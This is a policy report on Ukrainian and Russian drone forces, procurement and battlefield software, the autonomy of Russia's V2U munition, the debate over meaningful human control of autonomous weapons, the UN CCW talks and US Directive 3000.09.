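Ukraine and Russia have each created a separate branch of the armed forces for drones, which is close to what the Pentagon plans to do with its new command in 2027. Neither branch controls all of its country's drones. Ordinary Ukrainian brigades carry out many of the drone strikes and choose some of their own weapons. Russia takes many designs and programs from volunteers, and its defence ministry then orders the successful ones in bulk. Most of the figures come from the two governments or from soldiers on one side, and both sides have reason to exaggerate their success.

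### Ukraine's drone branch

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy founded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces by decree in June 2024. The branch's command plans operations, trains its own units and collects lessons from combat, while a directorate in the General Staff handles staffing, equipment and ideas for using drones (Parfonov, 2026, *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization*). In March 2026 the branch had five brigades, nine regiments and twelve separate battalions.

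Every army brigade also has a drone battalion. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that drones hit more than 105,200 targets in February 2026, and that the separate drone branch accounted for a quarter of them. By his count, Ukraine has set up a drone branch but still leaves most drone strikes to other forces. The figures can't show which units did the most damage, because a foot soldier counts the same as a radar.

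The arrangement causes friction at the front. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) explains that the branch's units can support an army corps but usually don't answer to the corps commander responsible for that stretch of the line. Autonomous Warfare Command could have the same problem.

### From a front-line request to a delivery

Brave1, a technology cluster backed by the Ukrainian government, helps small companies develop drones, register them for military use and find buyers. It also runs Brave1 Market, an online catalogue for military units. The defence ministry's Defence Procurement Agency handles contracts and payments through another platform, DOT-Chain Defence. Units can buy drones with defence budget money or with points they earn in combat.

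The 25th Brigade used DOT-Chain Defence to buy 100 fibre-optic drones for the fighting around Pokrovsk. These drones trail a thin cable, so radio jamming can't cut the pilot's link. The brigade asked the manufacturer its questions directly and received the drones in 10 days, according to *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine’s drone industry*. A manufacturer quoted there said units had previously waited seven, eight or even ten months.

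The ministry began the scheme in July 2025 with 12 brigades, allotting each about 50 million hryvnias (roughly $1.2 million). In the first month, manufacturers delivered 5,600 drones worth 216 million hryvnias. At that average price, one brigade's allotment would buy about 1,300 drones.

A purchase with points starts with an earlier strike. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *How military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* sets out the process:

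1. The unit uploads video of a hit to Delta, the armed forces' battlefield software. Once the hit is verified, the unit receives points.
2. An authorised member of the unit chooses a drone in Brave1 Market and names the district for delivery.
3. The manufacturer agrees the exact place with the unit and delivers the drones there.
4. The manufacturer, the unit's commander and the procurement agency sign for the goods, and the agency pays.

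The 3rd Assault Brigade was the first unit to receive drones this way and waited six days for them, according to Digital State's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. In the first year, from August 2025, more than 400 units used points to order about 500,000 items worth $1 billion, according to *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. By November 2026 the total had passed $2 billion and the catalogue held 1,800 items, according to Mukhina (2026) in Euromaidan Press. The total would have had to double in little more than three months, so the later figure may include other kinds of purchase.

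Central purchasing still handles most of the money. Between January and May 2026, units received equipment worth 31.4 billion hryvnias (about $700 million) through DOT-Chain Defence, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *1.2 million weapons in a year* reports that Ukraine contracted about $8 billion worth of drones in the first half of the year. The periods differ, and one figure counts deliveries while the other counts contracts, but the second figure is more than ten times the first.

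### What the points reward

In 2025 a Ukrainian unit earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 6 for an infantryman. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that the reward for a casualty later rose to 12. A tank had been worth nearly seven casualties and was now worth between three and four. The government can influence what hundreds of units attack by changing these values, without ordering them to attack anything. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, evacuating the wounded and delivering supplies by robot.

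The points system gives more equipment to units that already do well. In one month, a single special operations centre in Ukraine's security service earned 11% of all points. A struggling brigade may need new drones more. It still receives central supplies, however, and officials use the data to find units that need help.

Points also give crews a reason to attack when they are unsure about a target, because holding fire earns nothing. Military lawyers could use the videos to examine doubtful strikes, but the ministry's guide only describes using them to award points.

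### How Delta grew

In 2014, volunteers fighting Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine began using drones to find targets for artillery. Their reports passed through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often moved before anyone could fire. The group, Aerorozvidka, responded with a shared digital map, the first version of Delta. One of the group's founders said the army largely resisted it for years and kept using paper maps, according to *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026).

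After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's Delta software combined drone video with tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses, and helped Ukrainian troops find weak points in the columns advancing on Kyiv. The defence ministry took over the software in 2023, and the defence forces officially adopted it in August 2024.

Developers added programs to Delta as soldiers ran into new problems. Drone crews were jamming one another and competing for radio frequencies, so developers added a shared timetable called Mission Control. Crews were using it to plan about 106,000 missions a month by late 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Another program identifies friendly drones. A territorial defence battalion wrote Vezha, which streams and analyses drone video, and the ministry later built it into Delta.

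Méheut and Konovalova watched an assault regiment use the network. The software put a red frame around a Russian soldier on a video feed. A duty officer entered the soldier's position, which appeared on every nearby unit's map. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. When the first drone missed, the officer sent the location and the video to drone teams from two other units. An officer from another unit said the time from reporting a target to the first artillery shot had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

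### Building from users upward

Bondar and Mande of CSIS give two reasons for Delta's success. Its developers began with what front-line soldiers needed, so soldiers had a reason to use each new program. They also connected drones and other modern sensors first and added links to older NATO equipment later. The Pentagon has mostly done the reverse, starting from a broad concept and trying to make old systems exchange data.

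Delta's history only partly supports this argument. Volunteers made a good product, but it spread through the whole army only after the invasion, and the ministry then had to make it the common system. CSIS's earlier study found that development went faster under the ministry than under the volunteers alone, although the urgency of war also helped. State ownership also lets Ukraine control its command software directly instead of depending on foreign companies, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives as one reason for Delta.

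The same freedom has left Ukraine with about 400 types of drone. Each type can need its own spare parts, training and connection to Delta. One manufacturer complained that crews often received whatever was available instead of the model they had trained on. Small production runs also raise prices. On the 85% learning curve described earlier, merging four equally popular models into one would cut the unit cost by about 28%.

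Variety still justifies much of this waste while the war continues. It limits the damage from any one jamming method, and competing for each brigade's order forces manufacturers to keep improving. Ukraine can manage the variety because all the units share one map and one timetable, but it probably doesn't need 400 types to get these benefits. Common batteries, connectors and data formats would remove some of the waste without forcing every brigade to fly the same drone.

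### Russia's drone branch and Rubikon

Russia opened a headquarters for its own Unmanned Systems Forces in March 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025) reports that the branch's deputy commander said in November that its regiments and battalions were already in combat. Russia plans to have nearly 210,000 people in the branch, but Parfonov reports a funding gap of about $900 million.

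Russia's drone branch collects requests from the forces and plans purchases, but a research and special projects directorate in the defence ministry signs the contracts for most drones and manages upgrades and maintenance. Russia has therefore kept buying drones separate from fighting with them, as the Pentagon does with its portfolio manager.

The ministry set up Rubikon, the branch's best-known formation, in August 2024, before the branch itself existed. It is a combat unit and a training centre, and it drew on experienced volunteer units. Its crews hunt Ukrainian supply vehicles, antennas and drones. They also open schools near the front and teach other units their methods, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

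This spreads good tactics quickly, but Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center* reports that Rubikon had permission to take the most capable crews from front-line units. A unit that loses its best pilots has to wait for Rubikon's lessons to make up for the loss.

In the summer of 2025 one Russian army tried assigning drone teams to zones by depth along its 32-kilometre front. The first zone reached 5 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian line and had 10 sectors. The second, from 5 to 10 kilometres, had 8 sectors, 293 people and 560 drones a day for attacking supply routes. Rubikon covered everything farther away. Commanders extended the scheme to a much larger group of forces, which had about 1,700 drone crews by the autumn. FPRI found that Russian drone units had become more capable, but the scheme did not produce a breakthrough.

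### Volunteer suppliers and their software

Volunteers in garages designed the Molniya, a simple winged attack drone made of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300. After it proved useful at the front, the Russian state paid for mass production. Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the second version in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets, loitering munitions that cost around $50,000 each.

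Project Archangel, a volunteer network that an entrepreneur founded in 2022, runs drone schools in about 20 cities. In 2025 it began helping the arms maker Kalashnikov choose independent designs for production.

Russian soldiers also adopted civilian software. Many marked targets with AlpineQuest, a hiking app, until early 2025, when a version with hidden spyware began sending out their locations and files. Volunteers and other developers have since produced Russian replacements, as CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes.

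The most widespread system is Glaz/Groza. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks, and Glaz calculates the target's coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet. Groza, on the tablet, works out the range and direction for the guns, and an officer passes these to the crew. After the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. The process takes a few minutes instead of the hours it once took.

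Svod is the Russian defence ministry's attempt to build a broader system that would give units a shared picture of the battlefield. The ministry announced it in August 2025 and planned trials for that autumn. An earlier official system had failed because of unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming. Russian military scholars estimated in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in this kind of software.

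### How autonomous the V2U is

The strongest evidence about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, comes from wreckage. Early versions could navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, but an operator could also fly them manually through a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication. They reportedly carried a small Nvidia computer and YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising objects in images.

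A drone without a modem can't receive orders in flight, but it doesn't necessarily choose its own targets, because a crew could load the coordinates of a building before launch. The V2U's recognition software makes autonomous target selection much more likely, and CSIS concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. How often the V2U picks the right target is still unknown.

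Evidence for more advanced behaviour is weaker. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so operators may have directed that attack. Researchers also infer from painted wing markings that the drones recognise one another by sight and fly as a group, but they can't confirm this.

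Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a completely autonomous drone, by which they mean one that takes a general goal and plans its whole mission. They write that the V2U comes closest. The American definition is less demanding, and the later V2U appears to meet it.

A July 2026 strike is harder to classify. According to The Insider, Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards a particular petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and software trained to recognise propane tanks took over for the last part of the flight. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

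That description leaves out the operators' choice of the petrol station. The attack was arguably semi-autonomous if they chose the station as the target and the software only picked where to hit it, but it was autonomous if they chose an area in which the drone was to find its own target. Either way, people sent an explosive drone to a place where civilians were likely to be.

### The human role in words and in practice

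Under Russian military doctrine, AI is meant to process sensor data and predict how battles will develop, while commanders make the decisions. A V2U drone without a radio link fits this doctrine only if the decision to launch counts as the decision to attack. The doctrine mainly covers command software, so it gives little guidance on how much a drone may decide after takeoff.

Ukrainian officials describe AI in Delta as a way to help commanders decide faster. Ukrainian AI automates some tasks, such as navigation and target recognition, but typically not the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking targets, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar and Mande count three to six people involved in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

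Both countries have strong reasons to reduce that number, because they are short of trained people and jamming often cuts the pilot's link just before impact. Every mass-produced Molniya can already finish an attack on a target its operator has locked on to. Software that also chose the target would save more labour, but it would remove the person most likely to notice a mistake.

### What a ministry at peace can copy

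Unit-level purchasing could work in peacetime. A central agency can check suppliers and sign contracts in advance, then give each brigade a small budget and let it choose what to buy. Ukrainian soldiers rate the drones they order on a scale of one to five, and the ministry uses data from the marketplace and the battlefield to write requirements for its central purchases. Any ministry could collect such ratings during training.

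Awarding points for confirmed hits is harder to copy in peacetime, when an army has no enemy to attack. Exercises can partly substitute for combat. In a 2025 simulation in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units using Delta inflicted heavy simulated losses on NATO formations, which revealed a weakness. But an exercise tests a drone only against the jamming its organisers can produce, and units would soon learn how to score well in it.

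Ukraine's delivery times depend even more on the war. Manufacturers can deliver in about nine days because units use up drones quickly and factories produce them continuously. In peacetime, a ministry that ordered on the same scale would fill warehouses with drones that might be obsolete within a year. It would do better to place small, regular orders with several companies and pay them to keep spare production capacity.

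A shared network like Delta is useful in peace and war, and its developers can start with a few units that want it. The case for a separate drone branch is less clear. Ukraine's branch works alongside brigades that have their own drones, so its record doesn't support taking drones away from the rest of the army. Rubikon's practice of sending experienced crews to teach other units would be easier to adopt and wouldn't require a new branch.

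Ukraine also lets units customise drones before ordering them, and planned to extend this to firmware, the software that controls the drone's hardware. Customisation helps a brigade whose enemy has just changed frequencies. But new firmware could change how a drone recognises targets or what it does when it loses contact, so it would need fresh tests. A peacetime marketplace could let units choose antennas and frequencies but require new tests for any change to target selection.

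## What meaningful human control means

Most governments, including those of Russia and Ukraine, say that commanders still make the decisions when their forces use AI. They disagree about how much a person must know about an attack, and how much of it they must be able to change, for it to count as that person's decision. Campaigners and many governments call the standard they want "meaningful human control", while several military powers prefer other terms.

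Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal weapon reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. The group answered that the promise meant little until the government explained what kind of control it meant, and asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained in a 2016 briefing paper for the group that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, with no idea of what is happening, takes part in an attack without controlling it.

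The word "individual" matters too, because if a week of fighting counted as one attack, a general could approve it once and leave the choice of every target to software. Moyes therefore warned against stretching the legal idea of an attack to cover more and more targets, larger areas and longer periods.

### Conditions for control

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave the phrase more content in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09. They looked at how armed forces already used weapons and arrived at three conditions:

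- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

An operator can meet these conditions without seeing the target or being able to stop the weapon after launch. For example, a crew that fires a cruise missile at a known headquarters 500 km away can satisfy all three. This is an advantage if the aim is a standard that armies can apply to ordinary weapons. But most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "enough information", because the conditions specify no amount.

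Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more demanding test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

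Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would hold fire because of a school bus, the weapon must hold fire too. Their "tracing" condition requires a link from the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

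On this account, a well-designed system may be under human control even when nobody is steering it, and an untrained operator with a joystick may lack control. The test therefore suits autonomous weapons, but it is hard to apply because the people behind a weapon can have conflicting reasons. If a commander wants a radar destroyed before aircraft arrive and a lawyer wants to check the target again, the ministry needs a further rule to decide whose reasons the weapon should follow.

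The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a more practical approach and lists the limits that make control possible. The proposals in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* and later papers would ban two kinds of weapon. One is any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other is any that forces design or use to attack people directly. All other autonomous weapons would be subject to limits on:

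- targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars
- the length of the operation, its area and its scale
- the situation, for example only places without civilians or civilian objects
- supervision, so that a person can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the legal argument for these limits. The law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, nobody chooses the specific target or the moment of the strike. The commander must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period, including any reasonably foreseeable change. That is feasible only if the number of possible outcomes is small.

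The limit on targets follows from the same argument. A tank is still a military objective half an hour after launch, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. An autonomous weapon that recognises the bus can't detect whether troops are still on board.

According to the ICRC, forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The proposal would therefore change little for navies today. It also wouldn't restrict the many Ukrainian and Russian drones that only lock on to a target their pilot has marked, because the ICRC doesn't count these as autonomous weapons. It would restrict weapons like the V2U much more, since they may search for targets near civilians and have no link that would let anyone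 stop them.

### What governments have promised

Directive 3000.09 requires American weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A person might approve each shot in some cases and only decide to switch the weapon on in others. The wording therefore does not by itself rule out any type of weapon, and its effect depends on the senior officials and testers who apply it.

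In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. British air doctrine from the same year, quoted by Lundgren and Wood, said that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop them. The doctrine is stricter than the involvement policy, which would allow such an aircraft if its limits were tight enough.

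France rejects lethal weapons that act entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In 2022 it joined Germany and five other European states in proposing to ban such weapons and regulate other autonomous weapons. The regulations matter more than the ban, which would have little effect on the weapons armies plan to buy because commanders are unlikely to want weapons they can't control.

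China's 2018 position paper narrowly defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, has indiscriminate effects, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expect. A manufacturer could avoid that definition by adding an off switch. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the criteria behind China's support for a ban technologically and logically implausible. The learning criterion is also a problem. Lundgren and Wood point out that forces almost certainly could not test a weapon that rewrites its own program in the field well enough to use it, so China's definition mainly describes weapons that a careful army would reject anyway.

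The table applies these positions to four weapons. Where a government has not ruled on a weapon, the entry is inferred from the wording of its position.

| Position | Ship's gun that a sailor can stop | Munitions that hunt radars | Drone that attacks any soldier it recognises | Weapon that changes its own mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, if officials approve | Possibly, if officials approve | Possibly, but very hard to approve |
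| Britain | Yes | Yes, within set limits | Possibly, within tight limits | Almost certainly not |
| France | Yes | Yes, under a commander | Possibly, under a commander | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has all five features | Yes, unless it has all five features |
| ICRC | Yes | Only away from civilians and with supervision | No | No |

The positions differ most clearly on the third weapon. The ICRC would ban it because soldiers can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and the law then protects them. None of the four governments' wordings clearly forbids it.

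### Twenty munitions and an ambulance

Suppose a commander has to clear the way for helicopters. At 14:00 the commander launches 20 munitions into a square 10 km on each side, where they are to search for and destroy the radars of one type of air-defence system for 30 minutes. At 14:12 an ambulance drives into the square, carrying a small radar that warns its crew of drones. The radar's signal resembles that of the target radars, and at 14:13 one of the munitions dives on the ambulance.

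Nobody chose to attack the ambulance, but several people influenced what happened.

| When | Who | What they controlled | What they could not know or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years earlier | Engineers and testers | Which signals count as an enemy radar | Where the army would use the munitions |
| That morning | Planners and a military lawyer | The area, the time limit and the search for civilian traffic | What would enter the square later |
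| 14:00 | Commander | Whether to launch, and how many munitions | Which object each munition would hit |
| 14:12 to 14:13 | Operator, if there is a radio link | Whether to call off the dive | What was sending the signal, unless a camera showed it |

The commander made a conscious decision, as Horowitz and Scharre require. Whether the commander had enough information depends on what the planners knew about the area and how the munitions had been tested. If scouts had found the roads empty and trials had shown that the munitions rarely confuse the two signals, the commander was in control and made a kind of mistake that pilots also make. If the planners knew of a field hospital beside the square, or if nobody had tested the munitions against small radars, control was inadequate before the launch.

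The munition fails the tracking condition more clearly. The commander had a strong reason to spare an ambulance, but the munition could not act on that reason because its sensor detects only radar signals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess people and machines together, so an operator with a camera view and time to react could make up for this. Tracing depends on who understood the risk. The engineers may have known that small radars could confuse the software, but not that the army would use the munition near a hospital. The commander may have known about the hospital but not about the software's weakness. In that case, nobody understood the whole risk, so nobody met the tracing condition.

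Under the ICRC's proposals, the commander could aim these munitions at radars, which are military by nature. That limit doesn't protect the ambulance, because the munition detects a signal, not the vehicle sending it. The ban on attacking people doesn't apply either, even though the ambulance crew would die, because the weapon targets equipment. The ambulance is safe only if the commander obeys the limit on situations of use and doesn't launch while the roads are open, or if a supervisor stops the dive.

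Limits on time and area also help, and some geometry shows how much. An ambulance that travels in a straight line at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour. To be sure that none will enter the square, the commander must know about every ambulance within 30 km of its edge. For a square with sides of length *s* and a vehicle that can travel a distance *d* before the search ends, the area to check is

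*A* = *s*² + 4*sd* + π*d*².

With *s* = 10 km and *d* = 30 km, this is about 4,130 square kilometres, or 41 times the area of the square. If the search lasts five minutes, *d* falls to 5 km and the area to about 380 square kilometres. A scout drone might cover the smaller area shortly before launch but could hardly cover the larger one.

A shorter search has a military disadvantage. Radar crews can switch off their sets when they expect an attack, and munitions that stay overhead for half an hour keep the sets off while the helicopters pass. The commander could get some of the benefits of both a long and a short search by approving the search in five-minute periods and checking the roads before each one. That requires a radio link or a new group of munitions for each period.

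The American, British, French and Chinese wordings would all permit the launch as planned. The commander chose the type of target, the area and the time, and the munitions operate only within those limits. All four governments accept that the law of war applies, so the commander could still have broken it by launching without checking the roads. The ambulance crew's safety depends on how thorough that check is, which the wordings don't specify.

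### Whether the phrase is too vague

American diplomats have objected that states interpret "meaningful human control" differently. They also argue that control over a machine is the wrong aim, since a soldier with full manual control of a rifle can still shoot the wrong person. They think the aim should be to ensure that the weapon does what its commander intends.

Supporters can reply that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is at least as vague. The law of war also relies on general words. It forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage, and requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions. Officers learn to apply these words through training, examples and legal advice.

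That reply is convincing for a treaty but less so for a weapons programme, because an engineer can't design a munition from the word "meaningful". A ministry has to turn the standard into figures for each weapon, such as the largest area it may search, the longest time it may fly and how often it may mistake an ambulance for a radar. The ICRC's list shows which figures the ministry needs but doesn't set their values.

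### Control before the launch

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who has studied how air forces choose targets, argues that the debate concentrates too much on the last seconds of an attack. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes the work that comes before a planned air strike. Analysts study the target, specialists choose a bomb and estimate the harm to civilians, lawyers give advice, and a commander approves the plan. The pilot may then release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud at coordinates that someone else supplied. If control meant that the last person to act must see and understand the target, many ordinary air strikes would not count as controlled, even though the air force as a whole controlled them carefully.

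Ekelhof is right that a ministry should look for control throughout the process. In the ambulance case, the planners had more influence than anybody watching a screen at 14:12. But the planners in her air strike example examined one particular building. The planners of the radar attack approved a type of signal, so they could not study the object itself, which nobody had identified yet. Careful planning can therefore replace control in the last seconds only if little can change between the plan and the strike.

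Spreading control over many people also makes it harder to say who is responsible. If engineers, planners, lawyers and a commander each did a small part of the work properly, each can say the fatal error happened elsewhere. The tracing condition deals with this by requiring at least one person who understands the whole. A ministry that accepts Ekelhof's argument should name that person before the launch.

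### Whether "command" is the better word

Hepworth and colleagues, who work in Australia, want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" implies simple machines and a person who manages every detail. As robots become more capable and each soldier directs more of them, the soldier's work will resemble a commander's.

The paper's model is mission command, which NATO and many Western forces have adopted. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and describes the intended result. Subordinates then decide how to achieve it. The paper uses Australian doctrine, which describes command as responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, and control as a narrower power over part of what other units do. On this view, a commander who launches the 20 munitions should define their purpose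 and limits and answer for the result, but need not steer each one.

The proposal suits an officer who directs dozens of supply robots or scouts, where constant supervision would waste the machines' abilities, and it keeps attention on accountability. Its weakness is that mission command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander wants. A helicopter pilot ordered to destroy radars would turn away on seeing a red cross on a vehicle, even if the orders never mentioned ambulances, but the munition cannot do this. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this difficulty, answering "Yes and No" to the question of whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

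Under the Australian doctrine, trust in a human subordinate must also match that person's competence at the task. For a weapon, this would require evidence from trials that it can tell the targets from everything else in the area. A ministry that adopted "command" would still need this evidence, limits on time and area, and often a way to stop the attack, which together make up most of what supporters of meaningful human control already ask for.

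### Where the UN talks stand

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported further work on rules for autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it and the United States for it. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a new resolution by 156 votes to 5, and the United States joined Russia in opposing it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution the following month, though such resolutions do not bind states.

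The more detailed work took place in the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also limited these weapons to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft no longer included that limit. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to restore the limit and add a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations. That draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and it included practical measures for human control and tests in realistic, variable conditions.

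Governments weakened the text again before they adopted it on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and deleted important paragraphs, according to a machine transcript of the preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed text still required control and human judgment and described how people should exercise them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

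Governments also read the agreed words differently. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. On that reading, a state could call the launch of the 20 munitions adequate control, and there would be no outside standard for judging that claim.

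The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered the report at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the conference decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, while *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block to Russia. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections.

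The parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide whether it should be binding only after it has been drafted. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task goes further than the old one, which was to formulate elements of a possible instrument. However, the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding text in 2028.

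Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as states did with landmines. After talks under the same convention produced only restrictions on anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of states wrote a complete ban outside it the following year. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Russia already argues that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. A separate treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, but it could still commit many of the 98 states to limits like the ICRC's and influence what their suppliers build.

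## How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon uses Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, to decide whether a weapon allows enough human control. The directive sets design and testing rules for nearly all weapons with autonomous functions. Three top officials must also review some autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding.

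In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the policy within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by 8 December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies only to Department of Defense organisations, so it doesn't cover armed drones that the CIA operates. It also excludes several kinds of weapon besides the mines and cyber weapons mentioned earlier, including unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The exclusion for hand-steered munitions probably covers a small attack drone that a pilot flies all the way to the target through a fibre-optic cable. If software takes over for the final approach, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and the directive applies.

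The department also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, including most decision-support software. If a program picks 50 vehicles out of satellite images and an officer sends the list to an artillery battery, the directive does not cover the program. It also does not cover the shells if they are unguided.

Weapons covered by the directive must meet general rules even if they don't need senior review. Their design must allow the "appropriate levels of human judgment" discussed earlier. The services must test them in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does.

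### Which weapons skip senior review

The department exempts four groups of weapons from senior review.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The department intends no mode in which it selects targets itself | A drone that dives on a vehicle its pilot marked |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends people | It attacks only equipment, to stop sudden or massed attacks on a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship | A warship's close-in gun |
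| Operator-supervised weapon that defends machines | It attacks only equipment, to protect a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | A gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down drones |
| Non-lethal weapon that works without physical impact | It acts only against equipment | A device that stops a boat's engine with radio waves |

The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because an incoming missile leaves a ship's crew only seconds to react. These weapons target machines, and an operator watches them. Senior review is mainly for autonomous weapons that choose people as targets or go out and destroy enemy equipment, and none of the four exemptions covers those.

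However, limiting the exemption to equipment protects people less than it seems to. A gun that defends a warship against a dozen crewed speedboats would appear to qualify because it selects the boats as targets, even though its fire would kill the crews.

### Who signs and what they check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering, who can judge whether the technology is likely to work, must also approve development. For fielding, the third approval must come from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, normally the chief buyer. Any of the three officials at each stage can veto the weapon.

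The Department of Defense requires them to verify the following points.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives people the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within its commander's limits, or else stop or ask | No separate check |
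| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use take account of the risk to them | No separate check |
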